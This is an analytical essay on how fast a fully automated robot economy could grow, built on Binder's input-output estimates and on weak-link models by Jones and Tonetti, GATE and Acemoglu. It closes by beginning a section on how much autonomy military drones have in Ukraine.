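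Growth could also speed up during the second stage as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar guess from learning curves in other industries that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. The total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years, which never exceeds six however many doublings there are. Physical limits would stop this, but the acceleration explains why they call the process an explosion.

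### A factory that makes factories

The one-year estimate can be explained with a model economy that makes a single good, which serves as material, machine and building. The economy produces x units a year and uses up a share a of them as materials and energy. It needs k units of capital (buildings and equipment) for each unit of yearly output, so its total capital is kx. A fraction d of this capital wears out each year, and replacing it takes dkx units.

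If nobody consumes anything, the rest of the output becomes new capital:

x − ax − dkx.

Dividing this by the existing capital, kx, gives the growth rate:

g = (1 − a)/k − d.

The self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which the economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

Take a factory worth $70 million that makes $100 million of goods a year, so k = 0.7. It uses up half of them as inputs (a = 0.5), which leaves $50 million. If 7% of its capital wears out each year (d = 0.07), repairs and replacements take another $4.9 million. The remaining $45.1 million is new capital, which is 64% of what the factory started with. In the formula,

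g = 0.5/0.7 − 0.07 = 0.64 a year,

and the doubling time is 0.693/0.64, or 1.1 years.

Real factories with similar figures don't double every year, mostly because of labour. If $30 million of the factory's output went to workers who consumed it, only $15.1 million would be left for growth, and doubling would take 3.2 years. A second factory would also be useless without a second set of workers. Binder notes that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital.

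The doubling time depends far more on k than on d. It would rise from 1.1 to 2.4 years if the factory cost twice as much, but only to 1.2 years if its equipment wore out twice as fast.

### Adding up 398 industries

A real economy needs thousands of goods in the right proportions. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates the self-reproduction rate for 398 American industries. He combines the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out.

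The calculation has the same form as the one for a single good. Output is now a list, x, with one entry per industry, and tables of numbers replace a, k and d:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, A records the inputs it uses up, D the goods that replace its worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs. The equation requires each industry to produce exactly what all the industries need for inputs, replacement and expansion. Only one growth rate, g, lets all the industries grow in fixed proportions, and a computer can find both that rate and those proportions.

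In that mix, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% in today's economy. Primary metals rise from 0.6% to 6.7% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4%, and data centres 0.5%. Shops, restaurants and hospitals almost disappear from the calculation because they don't help to build factories.

Binder starts with free labour and then adds one cost at a time. The table gives the yearly growth rate after each addition, with the doubling time in brackets.

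| Costs included | Plants run as now | Plants run around the clock with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 year) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| Construction lags | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
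| Consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots can change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews, but furnaces still have to cool and cutting tools still wear out.

The result is similar in other countries. Using coarser tables with 45 industries, Binder finds free-labour rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The rate for the United States is 0.54, which is also the average. He excludes Britain because of faulty data and Ireland because multinational companies book profits there that Irish factories didn't produce.

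### Robots and computers in place of workers

The robots in Binder's main estimate cost $30,000 each and work every hour of the year at human speed, so each replaces about four full-time workers. Their control software runs in data centres. Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that basis, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, replaces about 130 workers. At these prices, replacing workers adds little to the cost of growth.

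Binder also tries a pessimistic case in which robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing. With plants running around the clock, growth in his table falls by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. The economy would still grow extremely fast, but the drop conflicts with Binder's claim, in his article for general readers, that a tenfold rise in these costs wouldn't affect the growth rate significantly.

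Even the pessimistic case requires better robots than those at work today. The slow $200,000 robot in the earlier payback example costs about 30 times as much per hour of human work as Binder's $30,000 robot, and it needs repairs and supervision. The computing estimate is just as uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so the true figure could be a hundred times his central one, in which case a $425,000 server would replace only one or two workers.

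Binder would reply that robots will probably be much cheaper by the time they can do every job, and that the price of a given level of AI has dropped quickly so far. This is reasonable, but it means that his calculation applies from when robots can do every job cheaply, rather than from when they can first do every job.

### Copper, oil and electricity

An economy that keeps doubling must mine poorer ores and drill deeper wells. Binder estimates that this matters little for most metals. Copper is the hardest case. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5%. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15%, and mining would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to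 aluminium well before then, since aluminium wires carry the same current at about half the weight, though they are thicker.

Rare earths are a problem because heat-resistant magnets need dysprosium, which makes up only a small part of the ore. Binder proposes mining enough ore to supply the dysprosium and stockpiling or throwing away the rest. This would be physically possible, but it would require many more refineries.

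Binder expects metals and other minerals together to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Fossil fuels are a much bigger constraint. Building the capital for an economy four times as large, which is only two doublings, would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. There is plenty of coal, but burning it on this scale would be disastrous for the climate.

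An economy could replace fossil fuels with electricity, but it would grow more slowly because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants need so much capital. At projected 2030 costs, and before accounting for construction lags, Binder estimates a growth rate of 0.45 a year with solar power and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with nuclear power. He has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the solar figure is probably too high.

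These rates are well below the 0.70 in the table, where Binder allows for energy by assuming that mining and drilling need twice as much equipment. That assumption is therefore fairly mild. Starting from the solar figure instead, his method gives growth of about 0.40 a year after accounting for construction lags, and about 0.20 after also accounting for consumption. The economy would then double every three and a half years rather than every 2.2. That is still faster than any large economy has ever grown, but much slower than the headline doubling time of one year.

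Davidson and Hadshar guess that resources won't stop an industrial explosion. They point out in *The Industrial Explosion* that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used materials more efficiently and improved mining. But past economies usually had decades to adjust, and one that doubles every year or two would have to adjust much faster. A reader replied that solar power could also get much better, since no physical law requires a panel to take a year to generate the energy used to make it. Duckweed, a tiny water plant, can double in a day or two with sunlight as its only energy source. This supports fast growth with future technology, but not with the existing technology that Binder assumes.

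### Waiting for buildings

New capital produces nothing until someone has delivered, installed and tested it. A delay of a few months hardly matters in an economy that grows 3% a year, but it matters a lot in one that doubles every year. If an economy grows at rate g and its capital takes L years to come into use, demand grows by a factor of e^(gL) in the meantime, so each unit of capacity ties up e^(gL) times as much capital. At g = 0.6 and L = 0.5, that is 35% more capital.

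This cost partly limits itself, because a slower economy loses less by waiting. For plants running around the clock, before any mining and energy costs, Binder calculates these growth rates:

| Average delay for buildings | Growth rate with equipment delays of 0.1 years | Growth rate with equipment delays of 0.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 6 months | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.59 | 0.54 |
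| 2 years | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones are added shortly before the project is finished. A one-year project therefore causes a delay of about six months, which Binder assumes in his main estimate. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but Binder thinks robot crews could finish in three to six months.

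Permits and queues for specialised machines could add to these delays. However, even with an average delay of two years, which corresponds to four-year projects, the doubling time in this calculation is about a year and a half. Slow construction alone is therefore a weak argument against rapid growth.

### How much people would consume

People won't reinvest everything. In economists' standard model of saving, an economy whose self-reproduction rate is g grows at

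(g − ρ)/η,

where ρ measures how strongly people prefer the present to the future, and η how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them. Binder's results fit ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, which turn a rate of 0.95 a year into 0.57. At those values, a little over half of the possible growth remains.

Binder doesn't put much trust in this model, and thinks competition would raise the saving rate. Suppose two countries of the same size could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview Fin Moorhouse recorded in July 2026, Binder argues that this makes it hard for any country to choose slow growth. The same advantage could have military consequences.

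One reader asked who would buy all these goods once people have the cars they need. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, so demand need not run out in the first few years. Poor people might still be unable to afford the goods, because they may own none of the robots.

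### Several years to the first doubling

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has plenty of restaurants and offices but too few machine-tool makers, so it can't start doubling every year as soon as robots can do every job. Binder models the shift from today's mix to the right one in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

He begins with a simple case in which investors put a fixed amount, I, into a fully automated sector every year. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital grows at rate g as well. If it needs capital K to match the output of today's whole economy, the time until total output has doubled is

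t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gK/I).

The economy doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of GDP, about what Americans now spend each year on structures, equipment and housing, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Cutting the investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector soon pays for most of its own growth.

Binder then models 71 industries, each limited by the capital it already has, and requires production of consumer goods to stay at least at today's level. The machinery and metals industries can double within months, because today's economy makes so little of their products compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest. They are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital, so Binder uses them to measure the economy's overall size.

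| Conditions (plants running around the clock) | Utilities double | Utilities quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of output saved, no construction delay | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% saved, six-month delay | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% saved, six-month delay | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% saved, one-year delay | 6.7 years | over 10 years |

Raising the saving rate above about 70% doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Taking apart existing buildings and machines for their materials gains a few months at most, because most of them are houses or are already making things people need.

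The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder finds the first few years of this growth roughly consistent with Denain and Rivière's range for humanoid production, although their range leaves out robots that build robots.

Binder measures the time to the first doubling from the point when machines can do all the work at an affordable price. To measure it from the arrival of AGI, a forecaster has to add the time it takes to make robots capable and reliable. Some of the rebuilding could happen earlier, since investors would expand machine-tool and robot factories as soon as they expected the boom. If control and reliability take two to five years, total output might double six to ten years after AGI. If they take over a decade, as sceptics expect, the first doubling would come more than a decade after AGI.

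### Machines built to last a year

Binder's main estimate assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when workers were expensive and growth was slow. In an automated economy, firms would not need offices, canteens or drivers' cabs. They could run average plants more like the best ones, and they would prefer cheap equipment that wears out soon. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment, because it does nearly all its work after it has become a tiny part of the economy.

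Industry could also return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. American firms have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. As a result, the self-reproduction rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. If robot labour is cheap, a steel mill with fifty robots and simple equipment may be a better investment than one with five robots and elaborate equipment.

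With these changes, Binder's central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, before subtracting consumption. The savings on offices are fairly certain, but the rest is much less so, because he has to extrapolate from small changes in wages and equipment to enormous ones. He also hasn't recalculated the effect of resource depletion for the new methods, even though throwaway machines would use more metal unless recycling kept up. The faster estimate therefore shows that industry could grow faster than 2017 methods allow, but it is weak evidence for any particular doubling time.

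### What the growth rates take for granted

Binder's calculation assumes full automation and doesn't try to predict whether it will happen. Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2026, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder would partly agree, because he accepts that full automation may not happen. He writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that it won't, which he considers a claim about technology rather than economics. If some tasks aren't automated, the rates above don't directly apply.

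The same assumption covers reliability. In the formula for one good, d accounts for ordinary wear, and repair labour is assumed to be nearly free. But repairing a failed gearbox means diagnosing the fault, fetching the part and fitting it in a cramped space, which is the kind of varied, precise work that robots do worst. If people still had to do a large share of the repairs, the number of human technicians would limit the number of machines. There is little evidence yet on how well robots could repair one another.

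The input-output tables also record averages in dollars. A dollar of "machinery" may buy part of a bakery oven or part of a gear cutter, and the calculation treats the two as the same good. Binder's capital data are coarser still, covering only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries gets the average for its group. Prices also include profits as well as physical inputs. Ireland's inflated rate is an extreme example, but monopoly profits distort the figures in the same direction by making a firm's machines appear to produce more than they physically do. In the fast-growing economy, relative prices would also change so much that a 2017 dollar would no longer be a good measure of physical quantities.

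Averages hide shortages of particular parts, especially during the transition. An economy with plenty of machinery overall may be unable to build robots if reducers or rare-earth magnets are scarce. These shortages matter less in the long run because suppliers of the scarce parts can expand too. Binder's steady growth rates are therefore more reliable than his timetable for reaching them, but forecasters most need to know when the first doubling will happen.

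Politics may slow growth more than any physical limit. Binder expects regulation to delay the build-out but not stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and a state that allowed it would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This argument is more convincing for factories than for their supply chains. A country that welcomed robots would still need chips, magnets and machine tools from the few countries that make them, and those countries could refuse to sell. But they would have to keep refusing for many years, while the temptation to sell grew.

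Despite these doubts, the calculation shows that growth could far exceed today's without new inventions if machines can do all the work cheaply. Even with solar power, construction delays and ordinary consumption, the economy would grow by over 20% a year. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether and when full automation will happen, rather than how fast factories could then build more factories.

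### From factories back to computing power

An industrial explosion would also give AI more computing power, because robots could build chip factories, data centres and power stations. The extra computing power would run more copies of AI or train better ones, and these AIs could in turn design better chips, robots and factories.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three versions of this process, which differ in how much of it AI has automated. In a software explosion, AI improves only its own algorithms and training. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it also makes the chips and everything else that computing requires. According to the paper, AI will probably automate software first and chip production last. New software can take effect as soon as a developer has trained a model, but more chip production requires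 new factories. The full-stack explosion, though slower, could still matter a good deal if software improvements ran out.

By Binder's figures, one server could do the cognitive labour of 130 workers, so matching the world's 3.5 billion workers would take about 27 million servers. They would cost $11 trillion and, at 12 kilowatts each, draw about 320 gigawatts. If Carlsmith's central estimate is ten times too low, the cost and the power demand would be ten times higher.

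Electricity supply could hold this loop back, since it is among the slowest things to expand. In Binder's model, utilities take about four years to double after full automation. Data centres could grow faster than that for a while by outbidding other users for power, but that would leave less power for smelting aluminium or running machine tools.

Chip factories may be a tighter limit. Readers of Binder's series argued that doubling the production of the most advanced chips every year would be very hard with current technology, because the supply chain is complex and waiting times are long. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital that a growing economy needs, so society could afford to expand their production early and generously. He acknowledged that his model might miss such a bottleneck, because it groups chipmaking with other industries. Even with enough money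 to build more factories, chipmakers can't immediately get the specialised machines that go inside them. It would be easier to increase production of less advanced chips, which might be enough to control robots.

The loop matters mainly because AI could invent better technology. With technology held fixed, extra computing power would hardly speed up Binder's economy, since labour would already be cheap and the supply of machines and energy would limit growth. More AI researchers could change that by finding cheaper solar panels, faster construction methods or equipment that needs less metal. Davidson and Hadshar expect some kinds of research to speed up only after an industrial explosion has begun, because researchers need physical equipment for experiments.

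The type of explosion would affect which countries benefit. Forethought expects an AI-technology explosion to involve the United States and the countries that supply its chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would give a larger role to countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states.

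## How tasks that still need people would limit growth

An economy whose machines could do every job might double in size about once a year. If a few jobs still needed people, growth could be far slower, even if machines did everything else almost for free. Economists call such jobs weak links. Radiology is an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but the Stanford economist Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, so hospitals with software that reads scans still need radiologists for the rest.

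### A ceiling set by the manual share

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of machine work leads firms to use only about 5% more of it relative to human work. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output.

Suppose machines do everything except a group of manual tasks. Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

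Y = [(1 − w) × M^((σ−1)/σ) + w × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, M the amount of automated work, H the amount of manual work, σ the elasticity, and w the share of manual tasks in total costs at the start. Y, M and H all start at 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / ((1 − w)/M + w/H).

As M grows without limit, the first term in the denominator approaches zero and output approaches H/w. If the amount of manual work stays at 1, output can rise to at most 1/w times its starting level, which is 20 times if manual tasks make up 5% of costs and twice if they make up 50%.

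The gains shrink well before output reaches the ceiling. With a manual share of 5%, 20 times as much automated work raises output about tenfold, and 100 times as much raises it 17-fold. After the twentyfold increase, manual tasks would account for about half of all income, so employers would have a strong incentive to automate them too.

### Moving freed workers into the remaining tasks

Assuming that the amount of manual work, H, stays fixed is pessimistic, because people who lose their jobs to machines can take up the remaining tasks. If people did all the tasks at first and then all moved into the manual ones, H would rise from 1 to 1/w, where w is the manual share. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on output would then be 1/w² times its starting level, or 400 times if the manual share is 5%.

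For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling is (1/w)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay where they are and (1/w)^(1/(1−σ)) if they all move. The table shows both.

| Manual share | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20× | 400× | 3.6× | 72× |
| 20% | 5× | 25× | 2× | 10× |
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 1.3× | 2.7× |

The columns in which all workers freed by automation move to the remaining tasks are too optimistic. Machines already do many tasks, so further automation would free fewer workers than these columns assume, and an accountant can't start work as an electrician the next day. But the limit on growth clearly depends as much on who can do the remaining work as on how much of it there is.

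### Why growth accelerates slowly in Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on weak links. They use an elasticity of 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They also point out that although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

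With this elasticity, software alone would raise GDP surprisingly little. Cognitive workers earn about a third of GDP in their example. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by slightly less than a fifth. By the formula above, the gain would be about 48% if all the freed cognitive workers moved into manual jobs, doubling the manual workforce. Either way, GDP would rise once, but its growth rate would not be permanently higher.

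To project growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which machines take over more tasks each year. New ideas make machines better, better machines automate more tasks, and automation speeds up the search for ideas. They run the model at two speeds. In the slow version, machines improve at tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American business since 1950. In the fast version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, and the gap is 9.5 points.

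In the slow version, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could have infinite income, but the result shows that weak links delay an explosion in this model without preventing it.

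These results are from the March 2026 version, and the numbers keep changing. The slow-case gain for 2060 was 19% in the January version of Jones and Tonetti and 15% in Jones's slides from May. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites a later revision with an elasticity of 0.2 and fast-case growth of 13% by 2040.

A simplified version of their equations explains the slow acceleration. As long as capital's share of income is stable, output per person grows at roughly

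g = p + x/(1 − σ),

where p is how fast people get better at their tasks, about 0.5% a year, and x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Automation raises growth mainly because it concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks. Since 1950, x has averaged 1.7%, which gives growth of just under 3%, before a small drag that Jones and Tonetti expect to fade. For growth of 10%, machines would have to take over almost 7% of the remaining tasks every year. For 30%, they would have to take over a fifth.

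This lets us compare their model with the physical lag estimated earlier. If AI already does the cognitive work, the remaining tasks are mostly physical, and the lag is the time machines need to take over half of them.

| Physical lag | Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 34 years | 2% | 3.4% |
| 12 to 15 years | 5–6% | 7–9% |
| 6 years | 12% | 17% |

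The slow case for robots is close to the historical pace of automation, while the middle case is faster than even the computer industry's 4% a year. These are averages, and growth would be slower at first, while manufacturers were still building the robots.

Bayesian Investor sees the disagreement in a similar place. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, and argues that the elasticity hardly matters once the remaining bottlenecks are things like energy rather than labour. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can also explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. The logic is sound, but 2030 is very early for robots to match typical workers. Robots still fail most precise tasks in independent tests, and factories couldn't build enough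 of them by then to replace much of the workforce.

The historical side of the model also has a weakness. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and its estimates rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation had actually happened half as fast, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Such an error would invalidate the model's dates but not its general argument about weak links.

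### Physical work in GATE and in Acemoglu's estimate

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives much faster growth. The model converts investment in chips and algorithms into computing power, and assumes that more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Part of the extra output then pays for more chips. Users can choose whether displaced workers all move into the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce.

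*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that the model, at its default settings, gives growth of 30% a year by 2035, and that growth may pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth that fast is compatible with weak links for a while. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 30% of tasks and moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks could about double output, which is enough for four years of growth at 20%. After that, growth would slow unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

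GATE's main weakness for forecasting robots is that it doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. In the model, plumbing becomes automatable once AI has enough computing power, just as translation does, without anyone first having to collect data on pipes or build robots. The model includes delays in expanding ordinary capital, but no separate lag for physical work. Ege Erdil, its lead developer, doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) called growth above that rate explosive and judged it "plausible but far from certain" by 2100.

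The economist Daron Acemoglu is at the other extreme. According to Cunningham's summary, Acemoglu's 2024 estimate assumes that AI could affect 20% of American tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In this estimate, AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27%, and since labour is only part of the cost, total productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowers this to under 0.53% because some tasks are harder for AI to learn.

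Acemoglu takes his inputs from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what language models could speed up, and from Svanberg and colleagues' study of when computer vision pays for itself, so his estimate leaves out robots that take over manual jobs. Binder objects that the calculation in effect freezes AI at its 2023 level for ten years. The objection is fair, because even digital AI has improved greatly since 2023. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of what early AI tools would add, and it is little help in judging an economy with capable robots.

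| Model | Growth | When machines take over physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Gradually, with some left to people until after 2100 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 | All by about 2060, unless some always need people |
| *GATE*, default settings | 30% a year by 2035 | On the same schedule as cognitive tasks, with most done within two decades |
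| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year extra for ten years | No takeover by robots within the ten years |

### One task in twenty

Binder thinks that a few tasks machines can't do would make little difference to growth. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can help with it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that someone will probably have automated the last tasks by then.

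Binder's figure of 20 matches the first ceiling above but rests on different assumptions. That ceiling was calculated with some substitution and every worker staying in place, whereas Binder assumes no substitution and moves everyone to the remaining task. His argument therefore works even if the elasticity is zero, as long as the freed workers can do that task.

Skilled repair shows how much this condition matters. Suppose 5 workers in 100 are repair technicians, and only a fifth of the other 95 can learn the trade. That gives the economy 24 technicians, enough to grow 4.8-fold, rather than the 20-fold possible if everyone could learn it. Training also takes time. If the number of technicians rises by 20% a year, a 20-fold expansion takes 16 years, whereas an economy that doubled every year would need just over four. Instructions from AI could shorten the training, and machines that broke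 down half as often would need half as many technicians. So a shortage of repair skills would probably slow growth for some years rather than cap it permanently.

Inspection should be easier to expand than repair. An inspector can use cameras and sensors to check several sites a day remotely, and a regulator can approve a design once instead of examining every machine. If the law requires a qualified person to visit each site, inspection becomes as scarce as repair, but legislators can change the law faster than anyone can train a million engineers.

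Permits are the worst case for Binder's argument because labour isn't the main shortage. Hiring former office workers as planning officials would clear some of the backlog, but it wouldn't shorten a consultation period or a court case. A fixed delay would slow growth only to a limited extent. Even with four-year construction projects, Binder calculated a doubling time of about a year and a half. A quota would restrict growth far more. If a government approves enough power stations each year to add 10% of today's supply, supply doubles in ten years and triples in twenty, however many robots are available to build more.

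His expectation that the last tasks will be automated in time is reasonable for work that robots can almost do. Making a robot ten times more reliable might take two to five and a half years at the rates measured for software and driving, which is similar to the roughly four years a 20-fold expansion would take. His expectation doesn't apply to tasks that people want or require other people to do.

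### Twenty times the goods and twice the GDP

Tasks that still need people matter much more for GDP than for physical output. GDP adds up goods and services by what people pay for them, so anything that becomes very cheap counts for less and less. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

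Take an economy that spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on personal services such as childcare. Robots then make 20 times as many goods, while the amount of childcare stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output rises to

1 / (0.5/20 + 0.5) = 1.9 times its old level,

and goods fall from half of all spending to about 5%. A statistician who kept the original prices would instead report growth of 10.5 times, because each of the extra goods would still count at its old price. American statisticians regularly update the prices they use, so their figure would be close to 1.9. All these numbers describe the same factories.

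Binder therefore measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. He argues that machines can build more machines just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Separating the two measures removes some of the apparent conflict with Jones and Tonetti. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class, caring for a dementia patient through the night and rewiring a renovated building. The first two would slow GDP growth without stopping any factories. Wiring could limit physical output too, because factories, mines and power stations need it.

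Forecasters should therefore ask whether a weak link lies inside the loop of industries that build factories and robots. Repair, electrical installation and construction permits do, and could hold back both measures, while most personal services lie outside it. People who want to know about wages, taxes or living standards still need something like GDP, because a household with plenty of cheap goods may be unable to afford a carer.

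### Rules that require people

Governments can also create weak links by law. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, lists legally required human involvement and physical manipulation among the limits on how much work AI can ever take over. The model also accounts for liability and the cost of checking AI's work, which can make automation unprofitable even where it is legal.

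According to Cunningham, economists at the International Monetary Fund expect AI to raise European productivity by about 1% over five years. They calculate that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together remove over 30% of that gain, if the rules halved AI's reach in the areas they affect. The halving is an assumption, and the estimate covers digital AI rather than a robot economy. Rules on machines that can injure people could well be stricter, as the unfinished safety standards for humanoids suggest.

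Some rules would limit growth more as the number of robots increased. Suppose a government required a human supervisor for every ten robots. The 350 million robots that could do half of the world's physical work would need 35 million supervisors, or about 1% of all workers. After the number of robots doubled five more times, they would need over a billion supervisors, almost a third of all workers. The rule could therefore become one of the main limits on growth a decade after it was passed, even if it didn't slow the early boom.

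An outright ban is also possible. Binder expects the early rush for machinery and construction workers to make physical goods more expensive. Voters would then face higher prices and the threat of losing their jobs before they saw much benefit, which would make a ban more likely.

### Whether competition would wear the rules down

Binder doubts that a ban on the robots would last, because any state that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. He thinks even an agreement between the United States and China wouldn't be enough, since the two countries would also have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology.

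This argument is strong for factories, because their products can cross borders, but weaker where a country can accept being poorer than its neighbours. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France still got most of its electricity from nuclear power. The economic loss from refusing robots would be much larger if other economies were doubling every year or two, but it would take several years to become obvious because the first doubling is slow. A delay of a few years is therefore much easier to imagine than a permanent ban.

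Governments may also restrict the technology for security reasons, and they can do so quickly. Binder notes that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model within days of its release. Such controls limit who can use a technology, but the government imposing them may still be promoting its own industry.

Public opposition could also weaken as automation advances. Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed workers and taxpayers. Binder compares a fully automated state to one funded by oil revenue, which can ignore its people. If he is right, voters who want to keep human jobs have the most influence before robots replace workers, and the rules they win might not last afterward.

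Competition between states puts much less pressure on rules for local services. A country that requires human teachers, nurses and home electricians doesn't lose those jobs to a neighbour, because customers can't easily go abroad for the services. Such rules could last for decades alongside almost fully automated factories, and GDP would then grow much more slowly than the output of goods.

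## What autonomy changes in military drones and ground vehicles

Competition between states puts heavy pressure on rules about weapons, even if it leaves rules about nurses and teachers alone, because an army that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war. This is clearest in Ukraine, where both sides use millions of drones and have begun to let software do some of the flying and aiming.

Few of these machines can carry out a whole mission alone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and arms makers that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard describes "task-level autonomy",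 in which software does particular jobs, such as tracking a target, and people do the rest.

### Six functions of an uncrewed system

| Function | Automated in service | On trial or in rare use | Mostly left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Holding a course through jamming; finding the way without satellite signals | Whole flights from take-off to landing | Planning routes; steering most FPV drones and ground vehicles |
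| Search | Sorting drone footage and intercepted messages | Drones that search an area alone | Deciding where to look |
| Identification | Marking likely targets on the pilot's screen | Identification with no pilot watching | Confirming the target |
| Decision to strike | No confirmed routine use | Russia's V2U drone, reportedly | Nearly all strikes |
| Final approach | Steering to a target that the pilot has selected | Dropping a bomb and flying home | Most FPV strikes |
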